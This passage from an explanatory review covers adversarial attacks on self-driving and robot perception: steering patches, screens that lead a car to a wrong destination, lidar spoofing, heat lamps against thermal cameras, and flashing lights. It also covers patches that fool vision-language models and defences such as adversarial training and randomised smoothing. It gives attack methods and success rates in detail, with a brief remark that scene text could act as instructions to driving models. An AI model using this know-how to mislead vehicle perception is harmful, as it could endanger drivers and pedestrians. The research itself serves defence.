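| Ghost objects (stronger version), every frame | 5.4 | 50 |
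| Weak interference, every frame | 13.0 | 70 |
| Medium interference, every frame | 69.9 | 100 |
| Strong interference, every frame | 0.3 | 60 |
| Strong interference, every fourth frame | 100 | 12.6 |

Very different drives can score near zero. Under constant blur, Transfuser covered 65% of the route but incurred penalties equivalent to hitting about twelve vehicles. Under constant strong interference, it committed no offences but got stuck after about three metres.

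All the scores come from one 1,130-metre route, apparently with a single run for each setting, so some of the differences must be chance. Without an attack, Interfuser drove so cautiously that it ran out of time, and it did better under medium interference. Its caution comes from a safety controller that restricts its commands. Sahu and colleagues credit this controller with Interfuser's smaller losses overall.

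These results are consistent with the earlier ones. A steering patch changes part of the picture and is designed to cause one manoeuvre, which a rule about direction can reject. Constant blur damages the whole picture, so the agent may miss a car or a red light while following its planned route exactly.

### Steering a car to the wrong destination

An attacker may want to divert a driverless car rather than crash it. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker drives about 12 metres ahead of the victim's car, with a screen on the back of the attacking vehicle, and leads it to a different destination.

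The researchers computed patches for five steering angles, from 18° left to 18° right. A rear-facing camera estimates how far the victim has strayed from the attacker's route, and a program chooses the next patch from

Δφ = −k₁l − k₂Δθ.

Here l is the victim's sideways distance from that route, Δθ is the difference between its heading and the route's direction, and k₁ and k₂ are constants. The screen shows the patch whose angle is closest to Δφ. If the victim begins to turn left towards its real destination, the screen switches to a patch that pulls it right. At red lights and stop signs, the attacker brakes and switches the screen off.

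In the CARLA driving simulator, the attack succeeded on 34 of 39 routes against each of two agents, SimLingo and a version of TCP. Against TCP, it succeeded on all 13 routes with one intersection but on 10 of the 13 routes with three intersections, because each extra intersection gives the victim another chance to return to its own route. One route was tested in 14 combinations of weather and light. The victim failed to complete the attacker's route in two combinations with heavy rain and one with glare from a low sun.

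TCP had resisted steering patches in the 2025 tests, but those patches could not change, whereas the screen can switch patches to correct errors. However, Sun and colleagues describe a TCP agent that passes its waypoints to PID controllers, and they mention no GPS rule, so their result does not show that a changing patch can overcome such a rule. They also did not report a simulated drive behind the same vehicle with a blank screen, which would show how often an agent simply follows the car in front. The victim's steering did change in the intended direction after about three-quarters of patch switches, so the patches probably had some effect of their own.

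Emergency braking and lane warnings are of little use against this attack, because the car keeps a safe distance and stays on the road. The hijacked car braked hard less often than on ordinary drives and ran no red lights, but it did not make a required second stop at two of five stop signs. Comparing the car's position with its planned route would expose the attack, though a passenger in an unfamiliar city might not notice it.

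The physical test used only small model cars, one following the other around an indoor track, with a phone as the screen. The patches turned the following car's wheels left and right as intended, but nobody has tried to divert a full-size car.

### A robot arm that closed on a hand

Outside driving, a patch has caused physical contact with a person. In *Physical Adversarial Attack on a Robotic Arm*, Jia, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) attacked a UR10e, an industrial arm designed to work beside people. A company had fitted the arm with a camera and the YOLOv3 object detector so that it could take a card from someone's hand.

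The software had a safeguard similar to tracking. It discarded detections with low confidence and closed the gripper only after the card's detected position had stayed the same for two seconds. The attackers knew about this safeguard and knew the detector's weights. They designed a printed patch for the card that made the detector miss the card and classify the hand as a card, steadily enough to pass the check.

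In 20 trials on the real arm, patches meant only to make it miss the card succeeded 18 times. In another 20, patches meant to make it grip the hand succeeded 5 times, and in the remaining 15 the arm still failed to grip the card. Sometimes the detector drew the correct box but the position kept jumping, so the two-second check prevented any grip.

The arm also has 14 built-in safety functions, including limits on speed and force. They did not stop the gripper from closing on a hand, but they kept the contact mild enough for the researchers to run the test with a person. A force limit works even when the camera model is wrong. The closest equivalent for a car is driving slowly, but a speed low enough to hit a pedestrian safely is too low for most roads.

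### What simulation, replay and road tests can establish

Researchers can test an attack cheaply on many real scenes by using recorded drives, but the recorded car cannot react. *Off the Rails* (2026) tests planners that turn camera images directly into a path. On recorded drives, the planned paths had a collision rate of 13.6% with one fixed patch and 38.4% with a digital attack that could alter every frame separately. Whether those collisions would happen depends on what the car does next.

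A closed-loop test can lower an attack's success rate because the car has time to brake or steer away, as *KG-ASG* (2026) notes in a study of dangerous manoeuvres by other vehicles. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) examines false data sent between cars and found that, when the simulated victim could react, an attack meant to hide a stopped vehicle delayed braking in 4 of 10 cases. Feedback can also worsen an attack's effect, since a small steering error changes every later image. *ReasonBreak* (2026) found that an attack sometimes hid a failure the car was already heading for, by moving the car onto a different path.

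Replaying an error inside the car's software, as in the Openpilot study and the Camry trials, tests only what comes after the camera model.

Closed-loop simulation can cover the whole chain from perception error to crash and repeat a crash hundreds of times, but its weak point is the realism of its rendered images. Daylight in the CARLA simulator bleached the patches so much that Wong and colleagues turned off lighting effects on them, although light was one of the main reasons patches failed on real signs.

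Physical tests include real light, cameras and mechanics, but they are usually run at low speed. The model cars in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) moved at 1 to 2 metres per second. A car at 50 mph needs about 125 times as much distance to stop as one at 2 metres per second if both slow at the same rate. Tests with small cars can therefore show that a false line changes the steering, but they provide little evidence about whether there would be time to recover at road speeds.

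The Tesla sticker tests and the Honda drive over striped shadows combined a real marking, a real camera and a full-size car, but neither produced a success rate. Even after ten drives without a crash, the true crash rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

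## Whether extra sensors or larger models remove the weakness

Most of the attacks described so far fooled one camera and a neural network designed several years ago. A common reply is that a car with several kinds of sensor will still detect what one of them misses. In a talk listed by AutoSens, a vehicle-sensor conference, the infrared-sensor maker Lynred argues that combining thermal and visible images protects a car when a visible-light camera alone might misclassify an object. Another reply is that newer models process a whole scene, so a strange pattern in one part should not mislead them.

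### Which errors a second sensor can catch

Sensor fusion combines data from cameras with data from lidar, radar or other sensors into one estimate of the scene. How much it helps depends partly on the rule for combining the data. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 10% of real obstacles, each report a false obstacle in 10% of empty scenes, and fail independently of each other.

| Rule | Real obstacles missed | False obstacles accepted |
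|---|---|---|
| Brake if either sensor reports an obstacle | 1% | 19% |
| Brake only if both sensors report it | 19% | 1% |

If a car brakes when either of its two sensors detects an obstacle, an attacker has to fool both sensors to hide an obstacle but only one to make the car brake for nothing. Requiring both sensors to detect the obstacle before braking reverses this. Many research systems instead feed the data from all sensors into one neural network, which learns in training how much to rely on each.

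Real sensors don't fail independently. Bad weather affects cameras and lidar at the same time. *Object-Centric Stereo Ranging for Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites tests in which the share of usable lidar data fell to 40% in heavy rain and 20% in fog, while a stereo camera kept 70% in both. An attacker can also look for a change that affects both sensors.

### How lidar measures distance and how false returns mislead it

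A lidar sends out short laser pulses and times their reflections. If a pulse comes back after time t, the object that reflected it is at distance

d = ct / 2,

where c is the speed of light. A reflection that arrives after 200 nanoseconds comes from an object 30 metres away. The sensor repeats this in many directions and produces a cloud of points, in which a neural network looks for vehicles and people.

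An attacker can fire laser pulses into a lidar's receiver. The lidar cannot easily tell such a pulse from a reflection, so a pulse that arrives 100 nanoseconds before the real echo produces a point 15 metres too close. Enough false points in the right arrangement look like an object. False pulses can also make a real object disappear, because a lidar that keeps only the strongest echo from each direction will discard the real echo if a false one is stronger.

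Manufacturers can make this harder by randomly varying the interval between pulses, which scatters the false points over many distances, or by giving each pulse a pattern that the receiver checks. Random timing protects better against false objects than against the removal of real ones, because scattered false points may still displace real points.

Adding a camera does not always expose an attack on lidar. Researchers at Duke University made a lidar system misjudge a car's position until it was too late to avoid a drastic correction, according to Power Systems Design's *Objects in Driverless Car Sensors may be Closer Than They Appear* (2022). A popular defense against simple lidar attacks worked only at short distances. Comparing the lidar with a single camera may not be enough, probably because the camera measures an object's direction well but its distance poorly. False lidar points in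 front of or behind a real car, on the same line of sight, would therefore agree with the camera's image.

An object's shape can affect both camera and lidar data. Lidar points trace the object's surface, which also determines the outline and shading that the camera records. In 2021 researchers 3D-printed objects with shapes computed to make both camera and lidar models fail to detect them. The attacker needs no laser and doesn't have to time anything, but does have to put a solid object in the road.

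Fusion also depends on the camera picture and the lidar scan coming from the same moment. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, by Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, describes an attack on that timing. At a closing speed of 50 mph, delaying one sensor's data by a tenth of a second puts an object 2.2 metres from its true position in that data, so the two sensors disagree about where it is. The attack works through the car's internal network, so it is closer to the gamepad hack of the Tesla than to a sticker on the road.

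### Striped patterns and stereo depth

Lidar is expensive. *Object-Centric Stereo Ranging for Autonomous Driving* puts a unit at $450 to $8,000 and a camera module at $30 to $80. A cheaper way to measure distance is a stereo camera, which has two lenses a known distance apart. Software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted sideways between them. The distance is then

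Z = fB / d,

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the lenses and d is the shift, called the disparity. With f at 1,000 pixels and B at 0.3 metres, an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 30 pixels.

If the object has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, a stripe in the left picture matches its neighbours in the right picture about as well as it matches itself. Disparities of 20, 30 and 40 pixels all look correct, and they correspond to distances of 15, 10 and 7.5 metres. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists repeating patterns among the ordinary difficulties of stereo vision, along with plain surfaces and points visible through only one lens.

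In September 2026 a team led by Sara Rampazzi reported using this ambiguity against a vehicle. They projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, and the following vehicle's perception system judged part of the car to be closer than it was. The error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). The team found the weakness in every sensor, conventional algorithm and neural network it tested. The announcement does not name the devices or give distances or success rates. Rampazzi stressed that a fence with regular bars can cause the same error without an attacker.

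A repeated pattern alone does not always fool stereo depth estimation. *DepthVanish* (2025) tested a patch with a simple repeated pattern at 7 metres, and the estimated distance was 7.1 metres. The patch's edges appear only once in the image, which may have been enough to match the two camera views correctly. The paper reports that patches with a more carefully designed structure fooled two stereo networks, RAFT-Stereo and STTR, as well as commercially available Intel RealSense depth cameras.

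Two other studies came closer to driving conditions. For *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025), researchers drove a small ground vehicle towards printed patches, from 10 metres away to 2 metres, and recorded about 144 image pairs in each test. The vehicle's cameras were 0.3 metres apart and as high as those on a typical SUV. It had no lidar, so the researchers calculated the reference distances instead of measuring them. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a camouflage that covers an object's surface and blends the object into the background of the depth estimate. In tests, complete driving software missed obstacles and planned faulty paths.

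A car braking hard from 50 km/h needs about 12 metres to stop, so an obstacle that disappears only within the last 10 metres was already too close to avoid. The short-range tests are therefore better evidence about false braking than about missed obstacles. But stereo depth error grows with the square of the distance. With the same example camera, a one-pixel error shifts an object at 10 metres by about 0.3 metres and one at 50 metres by 7 to 10 metres, so a pattern that causes only a small mismatch might still matter at long range. Stripes should not change lidar's distance measurements, because lidar does not work by matching two images.

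### Heat lamps and thermal cameras

Thermal cameras detect the infrared radiation that warm objects give off, so they can pick out a pedestrian in darkness or fog. Zoox, Nuro and other developers have added them to vehicles. Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The Heat is On*, misled three such cameras with a ceramic heat lamp of the kind sold for terrariums. Drivers cannot see the lamp's radiation, and they cannot feel its heat from more than about a metre away.

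The main weakness is in how the camera adjusts contrast. Its sensor records thousands of levels of heat, which the software has to squeeze into 256 levels of brightness. Normally it does so unevenly, to keep detail where most of the scene lies. When temperatures in a scene vary widely, the adjustment can become a plain linear scale:

I′ = α · 255 · (I − I_min) / (I_max − I_min).

Here I is the raw value at a pixel, I_min and I_max are the lowest and highest values in the picture, and α was 0.83 for one of the cameras. If the raw values run from 1,000 to 2,000 and a pedestrian is at 1,800, the pedestrian's brightness is 169. If a lamp then raises the highest value to 10,000, the brightness drops to 19, and the pedestrian almost merges with the background. The lamp can do this from anywhere in the picture because it changes the scale for every pixel.

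The researchers could also create false pedestrians. Every few minutes, the camera corrects for sensor drift by subtracting its estimate of the constant noise. If a hot object is in view before a correction and then disappears, the camera keeps subtracting the object's heat, which leaves a silhouette in the picture until the next correction.

In the road tests, a car carried the cameras at 40 km/h. To hide a pedestrian, the researchers placed the lamp beside a person standing 50 metres ahead. To create a false pedestrian, they exposed the cameras to a shaped lamp, from 0.5 metres away for two cameras and 3 metres for the FLIR Boson, then drove 500 metres. They used three detectors to look for people in the recorded images.

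| Camera | Pictures in which the detectors missed the pedestrian | Pictures with a false pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| FLIR Boson | 100% | at least 55.1% |
| InfiRay T2S | 93% to 100% | at least 91.8% |
| XK-C130 | 43% to 78% | at least 83.6% |

The detectors' output did not control the car, so these tests measure perception, not driving. In the first outdoor tests, where a pedestrian crossed 5 to 12 metres from the cameras, Bhupathiraju and colleagues had also set the Boson so that its contrast adjustment became linear. This happens naturally only in some scenes: 19% of those in a standard collection of thermal driving pictures at one typical setting, and 32% at a higher one. However, detectors also missed between 66% and 87% of pedestrians in simulations of two other contrast-adjustment methods.

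The most relevant test of whether extra sensors help used two models that combine thermal and visible images. The researchers digitally added the lamp's effect to the thermal images and left the visible ones unchanged, so a detector that used only the visible images would have been unaffected. Both models had scored at least 0.94 out of 1 for detecting pedestrians. With a lamp 3 metres away, one lost 0.80 of its score and the other lost 0.31.

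Bhupathiraju and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to look for pedestrians mainly in the thermal picture, where people usually stand out. The model that lost less chooses which picture to rely on for each object. It was no safer against false pedestrians. Reflections of a shaped lamp inside the camera's lens fooled it in up to 98.0% of pictures, compared with 91.1% for the other model. But the lamp had to be within about 2 metres of the camera, and at 2.5 km/h the success rate on a thermal camera alone fell to 24–76%, depending on the detector.

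An attacker can also change the heat pattern of the scene without exploiting the camera's software. The survey *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026) cites a $5 board of small bulbs that lowered a detector's average precision for pedestrians by 34.5% in recorded thermal video.

### Pulsed light and high-dynamic-range cameras

Many cameras merge several exposures of different lengths into one high-dynamic-range (HDR) picture to keep detail in both bright and dark areas. The merging software assumes that the light stays the same between exposures. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) violated that assumption with a flashing light. They cite a commercial sensor with exposures of about 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds. A brief flash can miss the shortest exposure and land in the longest, so the exposures record different lighting before any neural network receives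 the picture.

The researchers placed the light 2 metres from each of seven cameras in a dim room. They compared the flashing with steady light and with flashes at random frequencies to separate the effect of timing from that of glare. The table shows the share of frames that were at least 80% darker than in the comparison.

| Camera | Compared with steady light | Compared with random flashes |
|---|---|---|
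| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera (no HDR) | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| Raspberry Pi AI Camera | 0% | 0% |
| Kodak PixPro FZ45 | 0% | 0% |
| onn Indoor Camera | 0% | 0% |

The Wyze result is the clearest. In all ten further trials, the camera switched on its spotlight or infrared lamp as if the scene were dark, and it never did so under the other two lights. The Module 3 result is weaker evidence about HDR because a camera without HDR did almost as badly.

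An eighth device, a comma 3X running Openpilot, was in a parked car with the light 3 metres in front of it. In 23% of frames, the area around a traffic cone was at least 50% darker than without the flashing. The areas around a speed limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter. Openpilot's screen normally showed a green path, or a red one when an object was in the way, but under the flashing light it showed neither. Domeke and colleagues did not examine the software's internal state, so the test does not establish that Openpilot failed to detect anything or would have driven differently.

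Distance and daylight weaken the attack considerably. On the iPhone, the change in brightness at 8 metres was about a fifth of that at 2 metres. In simulation, even a stronger light changed the picture by less than about 8% in daytime. On the road, the attacker would need a bright light close to the front of the car, most likely at night, when the driver would also notice the light.

### How far extra sensors help

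The flashing light, the striped patterns and the printed patches that hide pedestrians interfere with cameras but not with the way lidar or radar measures distance. The argument for extra sensors is therefore strong when a solid object is in the car's path, and it fits the earlier simulations in which automatic braking with independent data prevented every collision caused by a false distance. Fooling two different kinds of sensor at once is much harder, although the lidar attacks and the 3D-printed objects show that it is possible.

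The argument is much weaker for the signs and lane lines in the best-known driving cases. Cameras supply most of a car's information about painted lines, the text of signs and the colour of traffic lights, so a lidar that measures the distance to a stop sign perfectly may add nothing about what the sign says. An up-to-date map could. The thermal tests also show that an extra sensor can make detection worse when a neural network has learned to rely on it too much, so a car gains from a second sensor only if its software can tell which of the two to disregard.

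### Models that combine several cameras

Some newer perception models combine the images from all the cameras around a car into one overhead map of its surroundings. This gives them more context than a detector that searches each image separately. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that a published patch designed for 3D detection affected such models about as little as ordinary car paint did (*Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*).

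The researchers then designed a camouflage for the whole vehicle. A program rendered a scene as each of six cameras would record it, once with the car and once without. It compared the model's maps of the two scenes to find where the car affected the model, then changed the camouflage to disturb the map there. The researchers targeted the shared map, instead of one detector's final scores, to help the camouflage transfer to other models.

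Lyu and colleagues printed their computed camouflage and stuck it to a full-size Audi. In 150 sets of pictures from different angles and distances, models not used to compute it lost an average of 51.18% of the detections they had made with normal paint. But the 3D detectors that the researchers treated as unfamiliar were other versions of the same model, BEVFormer. A detection also counted as lost if the model found the car but placed its box too inaccurately.

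### Planners that go from pictures to a path

The four planners in *Off the Rails* go straight from camera images to a path, without producing a separate list of objects that a programmer can check. They start with a fixed set of possible paths, as many as 16,384 in one planner. A neural network scores each path against the current scene, and the car is meant to follow the one with the highest score. The set already contains many paths that are dangerous in the wrong scene, so an attacker only needs to raise the score of one of them above that of the safe choice.

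Picking the highest score is a sudden switch, which has no useful gradient. The attack therefore replaces it, during optimisation only, with a weighted average of all the paths:

τ̂ = Σᵥ wᵥτᵥ, where wᵥ = exp(βℓᵥ) / Σᵤ exp(βℓᵤ).

Here τᵥ is a path, ℓᵥ is its score, and a larger β brings the average closer to the single best path. The attacker can now calculate how changing each pixel shifts the average, and alter the pixels to push the average path forwards, sideways or into sudden braking.

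On one recorded drive, a computed patch had a published success rate of 100% on all four planners, but this figure means little. A patch of random colours also scored 100% on two of them, and every score was either 0% or 100%, which suggests that the researchers counted a whole drive as one success or failure. The collision rates are more informative, although they move in steps of 8.33%, as they would with only 12 scenes. The computed patch caused collisions in one to three more scenes, depending on the planner.

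The results for all the recorded drives are more useful because they show the share of scenes in which the planned path led to a collision.

| Planner | No patch | Random patch | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |

The computed pattern clearly matters for DiffusionDrive and GTRS-Aug but made little difference for GTRS-DP. That is not evidence that GTRS-DP interprets scenes better, because it had the highest collision rate without any attack, and its rate rose to 50.7%, the worst of the four, when the attacker could alter every front-camera picture separately. One fixed patch has to work in many different scenes, and the search may not have found a good one for GTRS-DP.

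The white-box attack digitally added patches to vehicles in recorded images, covering about half of each vehicle's bounding box. Printing the patches and changes in lighting would probably weaken them. None of the planners had a final geometric check to reject unsafe paths, whereas a GPS rule protected two of the simulated driving agents from steering patches.

### Vision-language models

The strongest argument that larger models remove the weakness concerns vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and can answer questions about a scene. Researchers have adapted some of them to driving. Such a model might be expected to reason that a stop sign on the side of a van is not a real one.

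Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *PhysPatch*, attacked general-purpose models with patches pasted into 992 street pictures from nuScenes, a standard driving collection. One goal was to make a model report a stop sign in a scene that had none. Since the attackers had no access to the weights of these models, they computed the patches on several open image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers describing its content. In its simplest form, the attack changes the patch to

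minimise Σᵢ [1 − cos(φᵢ(x′), φᵢ(x*))].

Here φᵢ is one of the encoders, x′ is the street picture with the patch, and x* is a picture of what the attacker wants the model to report. The cosine is 1 when an encoder represents both pictures in the same way. The attack then relies on transfer. The attackers also used GPT-4o to choose a place in each scene where someone could plausibly attach a patch.

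| Model | Older patch attack (DAPatch) | Guo and colleagues' patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.9% | 40.3% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-13B | 8.8% | 38.4% |
| Llama-3.2-90B-Vision | 2.4% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3% | 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 1.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.6% | 14.5% |

No model reported the target in the unaltered pictures. The older attack almost never worked, but this did not show that the models resist patches, because an attack designed for them worked many times as often. Larger models were not reliably safer, since the 90-billion-parameter Llama model did about as badly as the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA. GPT-4.1 did better than the older GPT-4o, so progress between versions may help. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and these rates can't be used to predict how the much stronger models their makers have since released would do.

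These models are also not the software that drives a car. Guo and colleagues excluded models adapted to driving because they considered them too closely fitted to particular image datasets. The method also fits the patch to one image at a time, whereas a patch on a real street would have to work throughout a car's approach. The closest evidence from a moving vehicle comes from simulation, where the agents that a changing screen led to the wrong destination included SimLingo, which is built on a vision-language model.

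These results support only a modest version of the second reply. Newer models resist many patches designed for older ones, and an attacker without access to their weights succeeds less than half the time. But each kind of newer model has failed when researchers designed an attack for it. Newer models' ability to read may also give attackers a new method. A roadside sign could mislead a driving model that treats text in the scene as an instruction, just as written instructions in medical images misled general-purpose models.

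## Defences and what they guarantee

Extra sensors and newer models make attacks harder, but the image model itself remains vulnerable. Researchers have therefore also tried to make the model resist perturbations, or to catch wrong outputs before the car acts on them. For most of these defences, the only evidence that they work is that the attacks tried so far have failed. A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation within a stated limit changes the output, but that limit is often much smaller than the changes an attacker can make with a printer.

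### Training on adversarial examples

In adversarial training, a network learns from attacked pictures that carry their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem described earlier, and gives the worst loss that an allowed perturbation can cause. The outer minimum is the developer's problem of choosing weights θ that minimise this worst loss on average over the training pictures. In practice, the training program attacks each batch of pictures with projected gradient descent and then updates the weights on the altered pictures, so the attack always targets the current version of the network.

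If adversarial training could always find the allowed perturbation that maximises the loss, a loss near zero on a picture would guarantee that no allowed perturbation of that picture fools the network. A few gradient steps only approximate that maximum, so adversarial training gives no proof. It also requires a strong attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the one-step attack and a large ε, the network learned to handle the narrow range of pictures that attack produces, but had no resistance to projected gradient descent. The network must also be large enough. Small networks trained against projected gradient descent ended up giving every picture the same label.

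Adversarial training requires a lot of computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that the usual ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much computation. Training their best network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of images only 32 pixels wide, took 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

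Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The table gives the best results that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) took from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models. RobustBench tests each model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

| Pictures | Largest change to a colour value (scale 0–255) | Accuracy under attack | Same model, ordinary pictures | Best undefended model, ordinary pictures |
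|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The last column overstates how much accuracy is lost by adding defences, because the best undefended models also have different designs. When Bunzel compared every defended model with an undefended one of the same or a similar design, the average loss was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Accuracy under attack has improved since 2017, when the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.8%. Bunzel's data include no models newer than 2024.

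All three leading models use *MeanSparse* (2024), a method that filters out small variations in a network's internal signals after training. Its developers tested it on a smaller network against an adaptive attack, which they designed to take the defence into account. This attack lowered accuracy more than the standard attack did, but the method still gave some benefit. The 75.28% figure may therefore be slightly too high. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead lists Bartoldson and colleagues' network as first on CIFAR-10, but that network's score is similar, at 74%.

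Larger networks and more data are unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, and that getting there with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many as their best network used. In a small trial, people also classified only about 90% of the attacked images correctly. A change of 8 levels can make a horse in such a tiny image stop looking like a horse, so part of the missing accuracy is due to the benchmark itself.

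These figures apply only to faint changes spread over the whole picture. A network that resists them may still misclassify an object with a sticker on it. In the ImageNet-Patch tests, patches lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained models about as much as that of ordinary models. A developer can instead train the network on images containing patches, which worked well for one of the sign detectors in the REAP benchmark, but the developer then has to guess what kind of patch an attacker will use.

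### Defences that hid the gradient

Many published defences have failed when properly attacked. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, all claimed to resist white-box attacks. Seven of them made the gradient useless to an attacker but did not remove the adversarial examples. The three researchers defeated six of these seven completely and the other partly.

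They found three ways in which a defence can hide the gradient, and a way round each:

- Some defences include a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding every colour value. The attacker runs the defence normally to get its output but replaces that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Researchers later used the same trick to optimise perturbations through a printer and a phone camera.
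- Others change the picture at random before classifying it, so each gradient points somewhere different. The attacker averages over many random changes, as in expectation over transformation.
- A third group passes the picture through a very long computation, along which the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. The attacker rewrites the problem so that the gradient does not have to pass through that computation.

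One randomised defence resized each picture and added a border of random width. Its developers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and described a more thorough attack as computationally impossible. An attack that averaged over the random changes reduced the accuracy to zero.

Defenders then began to test their own work with adaptive attacks, but often not well enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen newer defences, nearly all of which had been tested this way, and bypassed every one. One of them, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of the network, in this case the top tenth, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture changes which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps abruptly. The gradient describes the loss only between jumps and can't be used to predict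 the next one.

The developers attacked the network with 20 to 40 gradient steps and with perturbations computed on other networks. They reported that a version combining the defence with adversarial training kept 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when pixel values changed by up to 8 levels. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average slope around each picture from 20,000 random perturbations, much as labsix had done with Google's service. After 100 steps of this attack, accuracy fell to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone would have kept close to half of the pictures correct, so adding the defence made the network less robust.

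Software that tries to detect adversarial examples can also fail against attacks designed to evade it. One detector added random noise to each picture and rejected the picture if the classifier's scores changed unusually. Its developers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues altered each picture until its scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another category. This reduced the detection rate of a simpler version of the detector to 17%, and one more refinement to the attack reduced it to zero.

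Athalye and colleagues list several signs that a test has failed to find a model's real weaknesses: one-step attacks beat attacks with many steps, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, random noise finds errors that gradient-based attacks miss, or an attacker who may change the picture without limit sometimes fails. Passing these checks does not prove that a defence works, because a defender has to rule out every attack. A fixed test such as AutoAttack cannot prove it either. RobustBench invites adaptive attacks on the models in its ranking because an attack designed for one particular defence cannot be standardised.

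### Randomised smoothing

A proof avoids this problem because it covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. The best-known way to get such a proof for large networks is randomised smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the standard guarantee in 2019. The software classifies many copies of the picture, each with different random noise added, and returns the most common label.

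Suppose the network gives the leading label to a share p₁ of the noisy copies and the runner-up to a share p₂. If σ is the strength of the noise, the label cannot change for any perturbation smaller than

R = (σ / 2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)].

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. In the formula, the size of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in colour values, which are on a scale from 0 to 1.

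The guarantee holds because a perturbation only shifts the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, and the network's labels for points in the overlap stay the same. In the worst case, a shift of size d lowers the leading label's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − d/σ) and raises the runner-up's to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) + d/σ). The radius R is the shift at which these two shares become equal.

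With noise of 0.5 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1,

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

Within the radius of 0.64, an attacker who changes all 150,528 colour values of a 224-by-224-pixel image equally can move each by at most 0.64 / √150,528 ≈ 0.00165, or about 0.42 of a grey level on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The perturbation that made the classifier label the panda a gibbon moved every value by 0.007. Its total size was about 2.7, more than four times the radius, although nobody could see the change.

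A patch is far outside the certified radius. One that changes 3,000 values by 0.5 each covers only 2% of the picture, but its size is 0.5 × √3,000 ≈ 27. A radius of 0.64 covers a change of 0.5 to one colour value, but not to two. Certifying the patch with the same shares of 0.9 and 0.1 would require noise of about 21 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, which is too much for any network to recognise anything in the picture.

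Randomised smoothing takes a lot of computing. It uses a sample of noisy copies of a picture to estimate how often the network would choose each label, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture to certify a radius at 99.9% confidence. At 30 frames a second, a car would have to run its network three million times a second to do the same. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no current defence combines a proof, practical protection and the ability to work at scale.

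Velasquez, Ewetz and colleagues raise the more basic objection in *Security for AI* that most research on robustness, certified or not, measures perturbations in mathematically convenient ways that do not reflect how different two pictures look. For example, a shadow across a stop sign is a large change by the formula above but matters little to a driver.

### Masking out a patch

A defence against patches can use the fact that a patch is confined to one place. If the software covers that place, the patch has no effect. The difficulty is that the software does not know where the patch is. In *PatchCleanser*, Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) solve this by trying many masks and comparing the answers:

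1. The developer chooses the largest patch to defend against and prepares a set of masks, so that at least one of them completely covers any such patch, wherever it is.
2. The software covers the picture with each mask in turn and classifies every version. If all the labels agree, it returns that label.
3. If they disagree, the software takes each version whose label is in the minority and adds every mask to it a second time. If all the doubly masked versions keep the minority label, it returns that label.
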